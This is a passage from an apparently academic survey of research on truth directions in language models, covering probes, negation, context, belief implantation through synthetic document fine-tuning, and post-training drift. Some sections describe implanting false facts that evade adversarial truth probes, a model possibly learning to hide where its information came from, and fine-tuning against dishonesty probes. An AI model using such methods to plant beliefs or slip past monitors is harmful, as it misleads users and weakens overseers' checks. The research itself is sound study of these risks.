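As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. This direction should capture how probable a text is, but it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on LLaMA-2-13B's labels. Truth and probability are hard to separate in the Spanish statements, where their correlation was 0.95 using LLaMA-2-70B's probabilities. The intervention therefore does not show whether the model relies on truth or plausibility when it labels a statement.

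Negated statements separate truth from probability much better. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so they are poor truth detectors even though their directions can change the model's labels.

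### Why a probe can invert under negation

Early truth probes also failed on negation. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, did not generalize to the same statements with "not" in them. They concluded that it had learned something that merely coincided with truth in its training data.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the other way. For a statement from a set on one topic, either all affirmative or all negated, the activation is approximately

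$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the set, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

A two-dimensional example shows how a good probe can go wrong. Let $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, with $\mu$ subtracted throughout. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the direction $(1, 2) - (-1, -2) = (2, 4)$. If the training data includes all four kinds of statement, the mean is $(1, 0)$ for the true ones and $(-1, 0)$ for the false ones, so the direction is $(2, 0)$.

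| Statement | Truth value | Activation | Score: affirmative probe | Score: probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones. Its score for a true negated statement is

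$$2(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right),$$

so everything depends on which of the two directions is longer. If $t_P$ is longer, as here, the probe inverts. If they are equally long, it cannot separate negated statements at all, and if $t_G$ is longer, it classifies them correctly.

The second coordinate is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It indicates that Paris and France belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them. Marks and Tegmark had suspected such a feature and called it "close association". Truth is the product of this feature and the statement's polarity, so no weighted sum of the two could classify all four statements correctly, as with the colour of a disc in Othello. If a linear probe can classify them all, the model must already have combined the two, which is good evidence that it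 computes more than an association between words.

Bürger and colleagues found a general direction that separates true from false statements at layer 12 of 32 in the post-trained version of LLaMA3-8B. They measured separation with AUC, here the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The general direction reached 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements. On topics held out of the training data, a second, polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, where false statements almost always scored higher than true ones. The general direction also worked for statements with "and" or "or" and for German translations, which were not in the training data. A classifier based on both directions was 94 per cent accurate at detecting false statements that models had produced in realistic scenarios.

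### The polarity direction comes first

Bürger and colleagues concentrated on one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four post-trained Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUC close to 0 on the negated versions, and AUC on those versions recovered only in the middle layers.

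Over the same layers, the general direction came to explain more of the variance related to truth than the polarity-sensitive direction. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined in a closely related model, each explained about a third, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

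This fits the example, with $t_P$ longer at first and $t_G$ longer later, although the formula only approximates the probes' scores because this study used logistic regression. It also explains a result Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis separating true from false affirmative statements pointed in the opposite direction from the corresponding axis for negated statements. The two axes were roughly at right angles at layer 12 of 40 and lined up later. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, these axes are $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$, and the angle between them passes through 90 degrees when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long.

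An accurate probe in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed whether a statement is true. The activations there may only encode that Paris and France are associated. Accurate probes in the middle layers are stronger evidence, but only for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues could not separate correct equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", from incorrect ones until much later layers, presumably because the model first has to calculate the answer.

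*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 study of small language models, reports that the separation between true and false statements peaks at one layer, after which attention and the feed-forward networks have opposing effects on it. An earlier comparison of four models had suggested that this opposition depended on model size, but the pattern disappeared when the study measured ten.

### Other topics, harder tasks and direct questions

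A direction that represents truth should work on subjects the probe has never seen. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes were more than 95 per cent accurate. In LLaMA-2-7B, the number statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two kinds of comparison shared a direction only in the 70B model.

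*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2025), found more mixed results. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes generalised well to simple logical transformations of their training statements but less well to the knowledge tests MMLU and TriviaQA. Questions in those tests differ from simple statements in many ways, so it is hard to tell what causes the drop.

Poulis and colleagues therefore kept the facts the same and made the statements harder to check. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained some of the information, but along a different direction. Performance began to break down at three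 cities. A probe trained on equations with one operation did worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three.

These failures are evidence against a single truth direction for all statements. They don't show that the models represent the truth of counting statements badly, because the researchers did not check whether the models could answer the same questions. If a model has not counted the German cities, its activations don't encode whether a statement about their number is true, so a probe can't detect it.

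The truth direction also changes when the prompt asks whether a statement is correct. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with ones that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in early and middle layers, while different wordings of the question produced very similar directions. Adding a question also helped probes generalise in some respects. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with two operations generalised poorly to facts about cities without a question, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with one. Perhaps the model assesses statements more thoroughly when its next word depends on the result, in which case probes on bare statements measure something closer to a by-product of reading.

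### Typos, word order and translation

Truth does not depend on how a statement is worded, provided that its meaning stays the same. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the separation between true and false survives changes in wording. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unusual the results were, they used perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text:

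$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the tokens. With the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they confirmed that perplexity corresponds closely to how often similar word sequences occur in that data.

Unlike in most other tests, they trained a new probe on each altered set. A drop in accuracy therefore cannot result from a change of direction alone, as it could with a frozen probe.

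On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUC of at least 0.96 and got steadily worse as perplexity rose. The model's own true-or-false answers got worse faster than the probes, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. With a non-linear probe, the decline varied widely between models, from almost none for Gemma-3 4B (−0.07) to the steepest for Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53), so greater size did not help.

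Negation was the exception, because new probes classified negated statements as accurately as the originals. The earlier failures therefore came from applying the old probe to new statements, and the models' activations had separated true from false statements all along, as the two-direction account implies.

Translation hardly changed perplexity, but relative to that change it reduced separation the most. This is surprising, since the direction found by Bürger and colleagues carried over to German. The test material may partly explain the difference. A native speaker checked the German sentences used by Bürger and colleagues, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation for a much larger set. A mistranslated word can make a true statement false without changing its label, and a typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city is meant. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore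 come from the altered statements and not from the models.

Even if the weaker separation between true and false statements with typos came entirely from the models, the direction need not be a detector of familiar text. Typos make both kinds of statement less familiar. A direction that measured only familiarity would give both lower scores, but it would not have separated them in the first place. The more natural conclusion is that models distinguish them less reliably when the wording is unusual.

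### Adding context

According to Poulis and colleagues, Stefan Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that a premise placed before a statement can shift a truth probe's output for that statement. We would expect this if the probe detects what the model infers from all the text so far. It would be odd if the probe detected only whether the statement is true of the world, since the premise doesn't change that.

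In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models either to support or to refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they computed a "truth vector", the difference between the activations that preceded the true reply and those that preceded the false one. To see how context changed this vector, they measured the angle between the versions with and without the passage. In all four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15, then levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset.

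Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with what it had learned. In Llama's final layer, the contradicting passages also rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did.

But these angles don't depend on which statements are true. The true reply supports a true statement and refutes a false one, so mislabeling a statement would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment measures how context affects the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with a statement. This difference may not be the truth direction that other studies extract from plain sentences. The experiment is better evidence that the middle layers integrate a passage with a claim than that they represent the claim's truth.

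### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class probe has to classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. Their example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and neither otherwise. A score halfway along a truth direction cannot clearly represent this third case, because it could also mean that the probe separates the classes poorly.

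They identify two other common mistakes. Researchers label a probe's training statements according to the facts, although the model may have learned something different, or nothing about the city a statement mentions. Most probes also use only the last token's activations, although the information may be elsewhere. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false before "Latvia", yet existing probes often assigned confident truth values to earlier words such as "the" and "of".

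Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for statements that are true, false or neither, using a method that selects the most informative tokens. They then combined the three scores into a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a guaranteed probability. A set with two labels indicates uncertainty. Across 16 models, they found that the signals for truth and falsehood are not exact opposites and that models have a third signal distinct from both. Some common probes were less accurate than asking the model directly.

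The third signal concerns whether a model has information about a statement, and a statement can be true even if the model has none. A true sentence about a village absent from the training data should produce the same signal as the one about Staakess. But the signal might just be a response to strange names.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented names with famous fictional ones, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In the statements about cities, the activations for invented places were close to those for real places. The average distance from the true statements was 0.58 for invented places, 0.40 for false statements and 2.28 for fictional ones. So the models represent fiction differently from claims about the real world, as well as distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar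 ones, though the wording of the fictional statements may account for part of the gap.

The researchers then retrained their probe with the invented statements labelled as true. This changed 4.8 per cent of its classifications for cities, 12.2 per cent for medical treatments and 40.6 per cent for definitions of words. Relabelling fictional statements instead changed 1.1, 1.3 and 8.2 per cent, respectively. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar claims expose weaknesses in how models represent truth.

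However, this experiment changed only the labels. The activations stayed the same, and so did the way the models represented each statement. The figures show how hard it is to draw a straight boundary that puts invented statements on the true side without changing which side the real ones fall on. This is hard because invented statements lie close to both the true and the false ones, which is reasonable for claims that the model can't classify as true or false. For definitions, the classes were also closer together to begin with.

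### What the direction tracks

Plausibility explains some of this evidence, but not the strongest part. A measure of how probable a sentence is would rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Italy", but the general direction correctly ranks the second higher. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 study of truth probes in role-play, warns that such probes may still track coherence or likelihood when applied beyond the simple facts they were trained on. A direction for likely text also had a large effect on the model's labels in the intervention experiments.

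Another possibility is that the direction marks what people generally believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot rule this out with their simple, uncontroversial statements. The role-play study offers some evidence against it. It used a probe to separate false statements that people of an earlier era believed from false statements they did not believe, and this probe was nearly at right angles to the truth probe. Models can therefore represent whether people once believed a claim separately from whether it is true, but this result does not show how models treat a mistake that is widespread today.

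Resemblance to the training text is harder to treat as a rival explanation, since everything a model has learned about cities comes from that text. The brittleness results indicate how far the separation extends beyond familiar wording. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain why training would produce a truth direction at all in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on texts in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In such texts, one false statement makes others more likely, so a model that detects the first can better predict the next words. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained models.

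In such a network, the direction separates true statements from false ones because this helps prediction. But the training text determines which statements the network marks as true. If the text consistently placed Paris in Italy, the network should learn to mark "Paris is in Italy" as true, and this would help prediction just as much.

Most experiments cannot show whether a direction tracks truth or what the model takes to be true, because the two differ only where the model is wrong. Researchers choose statements that models are very likely to get right, so that mistakes do not confuse the results. *Social Priors*, a 2026 paper on how descriptions of users affect models, includes a case where the two differ. It computed a general truth direction once, at layer 49 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to 15 models. The direction still separated true from false ordinary statements,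 with a median AUC of 0.96. The paper also scored claims from four rival accounts of the world, one of which each model had as its own. In all 12 cases that could be tested, negating a claim lowered its score if it came from the model's own account and raised it if it came from one of the other three.

A direction that tracked truth itself would score a claim the same way in every model, since the facts are the same for all of them. The scores instead varied with the account that the model had learned, so the direction is better described as tracking "what the model takes to be true". Here the phrase means only that the model's information favours the claim over its negation, and whether that amounts to belief depends on further conditions. The evidence for such a direction is good for simple statements in familiar wording, from the middle layers onwards, but poor for statements that need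 counting or several steps of arithmetic.

### From a mark to a truth-bearer

A mark of this kind does not show which statement it applies to. This is almost inevitable given how researchers compute the direction. They take the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, averaging over hundreds of statements to remove what is specific to each one, including the proposition it expresses.

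If a model marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true, the mark is wrong, but only the mark and the proposition together could be false. The full activation at the end of the sentence might contain both, since the probe uses only one of its several thousand dimensions. That single vector would then be a serious candidate for a truth-bearer. Alternatively, the model might store the tower and the city at the words that introduced them, and only the mark at the full stop. The candidate would then be a pattern across several positions, as it was for "Greg lives in Italy".

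To establish that the truth direction marks particular propositions as true or false, researchers would have to show that later layers use the mark together with the proposition. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE, but the model could produce that label from the mark alone, without using what the statement says. A more demanding experiment would give the model two false statements, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that the Colosseum is in Paris, and shift only the first statement's activations toward "true". If the model then recommended Rome to someone who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower, but did not send visitors to Paris for the Colosseum, the mark would apply to a particular proposition and affect what the model does with it. The mark would also need a function that it can fail to perform, since otherwise a wrong mark would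 be just another state of the network. Predicting mostly reliable text could supply such a function, as it seems to in the toy network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained.

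## Whether a fact inserted by training behaves like a belief

Shifting an activation affects only one run of a model. To find out whether a model can keep a falsehood and use it like its other information, researchers train it on text that presents the falsehood as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts and measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. A deeply held fact affects distantly related tasks, survives challenges, and has internal representations like those of genuine knowledge.

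### How the documents are made

Rowan Wang and colleagues described the method, synthetic document fine-tuning, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in April 2025. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the invented version, they approved it by 52 to 48 per cent, with unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week ban took effect immediately. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents.

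Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model with 80 layers, to predict text as in pretraining. For each fact, they used 40,000 invented documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Each invented document began with a short tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web documents, the model tended to mention the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

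They compared this training with prompting and direct weight edits. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts meant to convince the model and used the most effective one. For weight edits, they split each description into single-sentence facts and then used AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same kind as ROME and MEMIT.

The 24 facts differed in plausibility. Some were events dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025, and contradicted nothing in that data. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as the Kansas vote. Subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, contradicted specialist knowledge. Egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

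### Three methods under the same tests

One implanted fact was the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the results cover only those that clearly fitted one version.

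Researchers challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted claim, or having another model argue against the claim over four turns. When told to answer from common sense, the document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that it had failed.

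| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the fact in distant tasks | Usually, but less for egregious facts | Mostly not | Usually, but less for egregious facts |
| Model keeps to it when challenged | Often not | Mostly not | Usually, except for some egregious facts |
| Standard truth probe classifies it as true | Usually, except for egregious facts | Mostly not | Usually, except for egregious facts |
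| Adversarial truth probe fails to detect it | No | No | For all later events and three of five earlier ones |

The researchers trained the standard probes at layer 35 of 80, using unrelated general knowledge. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true claim it replaced as false. Prompting passed this test for most kinds of fact, even though the prompted model often gave up the same claims under pressure. A truth probe can therefore classify a claim as true in a model that will reject it under pressure. This fits the earlier evidence that a premise in the prompt can shift a probe's output, and means passing a standard probe is not enough for belief.

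For the adversarial test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe at layer 15 of 32 to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. Because the training set labelled the other implanted falsehoods as false, the probe could use any direction that distinguished them from truths. It still failed to classify as false the most plausible falsehoods implanted by training on documents.

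A probe can detect an inserted fact even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder showed that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a text is. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than web text does, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

Resistance to challenges is also ambiguous evidence of belief, since a rigid habit could survive them too. Slocum and colleagues let a document-trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and asked it to look for contradictions. This barely changed its answers, and it switched between the false and true versions in at most 10 per cent of its reasoning. They suggest that its training may never have taught it to question what it holds firmly.

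### Believing and pretending

People can reason from a claim they only suppose to be true, so using a fact in distant tasks does not prove belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore compared document training with a prompt telling an unmodified model to pretend the fact was true. The pretending model did well on ordinary questions. But when a false answer would cause real harm, it gave that answer much less often than the document-trained model, at least for subtle falsehoods and false versions of past events.

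Whether training produces a belief-like state or a pretence depends on more than the claims in the training text. In one version, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. The model could recognise this when asked, but the warning weakened the effect of training only for egregious facts. In another version, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told it to act as if they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer treated the facts as true. The model learned to produce text asserting the falsehoods in both versions, but it learned to do so as a pretence only in the second.

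### Training a model to accept the prompt

Prompting seems to fail because the model repeats a claim but still has the information to reject it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to overcome this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag before it. They then put new false facts in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked for the elevation of Canada's capital.

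On simple questions, the original model acted on new false facts in 9 per cent of cases without attributing them to the prompt. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The model had not seen these claims in training, so it had learned a general way of treating whatever the tag contained. In Chalmers's terms, this resembles an active judgment more than a dispositional belief, because the model can use the claim about New York only while it is in the prompt.

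Sutradhar and Roger also applied the Jacobian lens to the middle layers and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared much more strongly when the original model processed a false fact than when its prompt contained no fact. In the trained model, a false fact in the tag produced about the same reading as a true one. A model trained on documents about a single false fact likewise showed no sign of rejecting that fact, but still showed signs of rejecting others. This is better evidence of acceptance than the answers alone, although a model could lack an internal signal of falsity without accepting the claim.

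The model also accepted the fact less deeply than models trained on documents about one fact, and it was more likely to retract a claim after a user disputed it twice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag improved the results, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned to hide where its information came from.

The researchers asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling them apart, while the model trained to accept the tag kept most of this ability. Document training may therefore work partly by making a model less able to tell what is real. If so, its success would be a poor reason to call the implanted fact a deep belief.

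### If gravity followed an inverse cube law

Genuinely accepting a fact should also change what one thinks about other things. Suppose that the Sun's gravity gives a planet at distance $r$ an acceleration of $k/r^n$, where $k$ is a constant. For a circular orbit, the planet's year is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^{\,n+1}}{k}}.$$

Under Newton's inverse square law ($n = 2$), the length of a planet's year is proportional to $r^{1.5}$. Under an inverse cube law ($n = 3$), it is proportional to $r^2$. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth. If the Earth's year stays at 365 days, a year on Mars should last about 848 days under the inverse cube law, but astronomers observe 687.

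Someone who accepts the new law has to give up something else. They could reject the observations of Mars, revise the planet's distance, or suppose that another force accounts for the difference, and the law alone does not determine which. Slocum and colleagues raise a similar question about the length of the Earth's year, and they write long descriptions of invented worlds partly to settle such choices.

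Belief revision is the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its other beliefs when it accepts a new one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) notes that researchers have treated model editing as a case of this problem and expected edited models to give logically consistent answers. The paper objects that some edits have many consequences that nobody knows. Other claims in editing research, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, are too imprecise to have clear consequences. The paper also lists the assumption that language models have editable beliefs among its open problems. We can therefore call an edited model irrational for failing to draw a conclusion only if the edit and the model's other information require that conclusion.

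Some consequences of an inserted fact are easier to score. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and identify the mayor of the tower's city as the mayor of Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test for such changes and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make them. The paper tested only single edits and consequences at most two steps away.

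Editing one fact can also change others that should stay the same, as with the Louvre. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that these side effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. If so, an edit spreads to facts with similar representations, whether or not they logically depend on the edited fact.

Models trained on documents were better at drawing consequences from the inserted fact. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet the model could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating it, an inconsistency that a rational agent would resolve.

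Even in the successes, the model may be inferring less than it seems to. The invented descriptions include implications of the false claim, so the documents probably state some of its consequences outright. Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. Greater variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but greatly improved its use of the fact in distant tasks. Variety should have mattered much less if the model had stored one proposition and worked out its consequences when needed.

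### Unstable edits and unstable models

Much of the instability of edited facts comes from the editing method, as the collapse after thousands of edits suggested. AlphaEdit and document training inserted the same false facts into the same model, but only those inserted by document training usually lasted.

This comparison puts weight editing at a greater disadvantage than a test with simple facts would, because AlphaEdit links one subject to one object and these facts were stories with many connected parts. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent" does not identify the amendment, but adding context before the subject changes the activation that AlphaEdit uses as a key. Generating more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help.

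The size of the weight change does not explain the difference either. Slocum and colleagues also trained with adapters whose updates had rank one, like a ROME edit. These worked much worse after one pass through the documents but produced strong acceptance of the inserted facts after ten. Adapters usually change many matrices across a network, so the update was still more widespread than an edit to one layer. But even with simple updates, enough training on varied text can evidently achieve what a calculated edit did not.

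Other kinds of instability remain under the best method and probably come from the model. The lower the probability the original model assigned to a false claim, the less successfully document training implanted it. This probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most tests. What the model has already learned therefore makes conflicting claims harder to implant, as we would expect if its information about a topic is spread over many connected facts. A model would not be more stable if training could overwrite Newton's law as easily as the result of a vote.

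Text in the prompt can shift a model away from both implanted facts and facts learned in ordinary pretraining. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models often abandoned the false one they had been taught. A search that returned the false account moved the unmodified model about as far in the other direction for most kinds of fact. This sensitivity can be reasonable, since people also change their minds when a source they trust contradicts them.

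The inverse cube law is harder to explain in this way, because the model used the law in one task and rejected it in another without receiving new evidence. It seems to have acquired several dispositions that agree on plausible claims but conflict on this one. There may be no single answer to whether the model believes the law. Its activations could still represent gravity falsely while it solves a physics problem and correctly while it criticises a text.

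## What post-training does to representations of truth

Developers do not usually intend post-training to change which facts a model accepts. Several studies have compared base models with their post-trained versions to see whether representations of truth change anyway. Post-trained models mostly keep the simple facts that their base models represent, and encode them in much the same way. But how the model gets from a fact to an answer can change a great deal, and in some models this change begins in the middle layers, at the words of the statement.

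### Frozen and fresh probes

Suppose activations have only two entries, and a base model produces $(1, 0)$ for every true statement and $(-1, 0)$ for every false one. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ classifies them all correctly. Further training could change these activations in several ways.

| Effect of training | True statements | False statements | Frozen probe's scores | A fresh probe that works |
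|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30 degrees | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.87 and −0.87 | The old one |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | $w = (0, 1)$, $b = 0$ |
| Shift | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 and 2 | $w = (1, 0)$, $b = -3$ |
| Loss of content | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | None |

The frozen probe still works after the small rotation, much as Tsatsos's harm probes did after rotations of up to 35 degrees. After the shift, it still gives true statements higher scores than false ones, so its AUC stays perfect, but it classifies every statement as true, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. After the large rotation, it gives every statement a score of 0, as it would if the model no longer distinguished true from false. We therefore cannot tell from the probe's failure whether the content is gone.

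A new probe, trained on activations from the post-trained model, can test whether the model still represents truth. If it beats guessing on new statements where the frozen probe from before post-training failed, the activations must still differ systematically between true and false statements. Post-training has then changed how the model encodes truth without removing the information, or at least something that coincides with it.

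*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that produced this kind of drift on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned models to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. With frozen probes, the activations moved across the probes' boundaries but the unwanted behaviour continued. When the researchers updated the probes during training, the behaviour improved, and a newly trained probe could still detect the property about as well as one trained on the original model.

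A frozen probe can fail even if nobody changes the model's weights. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied methods that adapt a model without changing its weights, by learning extra vectors that the model processes along with the prompt. A probe trained with the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on that prompt (where 1 is perfect) and between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted prompts. But meaningless padding of the same length also lowered the probe's score, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to what the model had learned. Anyone who uses a frozen truth probe to measure a fine-tuned model's beliefs needs to check for this. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses such probes and tests how far they drift on each fine-tuned model's own activations.

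### The same facts in the same places

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two post-trained versions of each, one after supervised fine-tuning alone and one after full post-training. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Following Marks and Tegmark's method, they patched single activations from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one.

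Patching had its largest effects at nearly the same layers and positions before and after post-training. For the Llama models, the maps of these effects correlated at 0.979 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The researchers had set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero, so the correlations mainly show that the most important locations stayed the same. They describe these locations as the places where the model stores knowledge, but neither patching nor causal tracing shows where knowledge is stored.

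They then patched activations from one version of the model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, so it could still use the old encoding of the facts. The reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the content intact but added new ways of encoding it, which the later layers of the base model could not use.

The truth direction was highly similar in the base and post-trained models, and interventions with one model's direction worked in the other. But the direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests changed, and the base model's version had only a limited effect in the post-trained model. Refusing is mostly a task for assistants, whereas pretraining already rewards a model for separating true from false text if Ravfogel and colleagues' account of the toy network applies to these models.

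Comparisons that do not focus on truth give similar results. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders trained on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the corresponding chat models only 7 to 8 per cent worse, although their features activated in different patterns.

### Negated statements before and after

The statements about Paris and Seattle are affirmative, and a model can judge them from the association between a city and a country. Laubrock's negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are harder. He tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. He compared the models' "True" or "False" answers with the outputs of probes trained on the activation at the end of the prompt, two-thirds of the way up each network.

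He scored both with a measure from the psychology of perception called sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}).$$

For answers, the AUC is based on how much more likely the model is to output "True" than "False". The function $z$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and anything below 0.5 gives a negative value. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest possible $d'$ is 4.54.

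Sensitivity ($d'$) does not depend on a model's threshold for answering "True". A bias towards "False" could explain why the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus gave that answer to almost everything, but it cannot produce a negative $d'$, because it affects all statements alike. A negative value means the model leaned more strongly towards "True" for the false statements than for the true ones.

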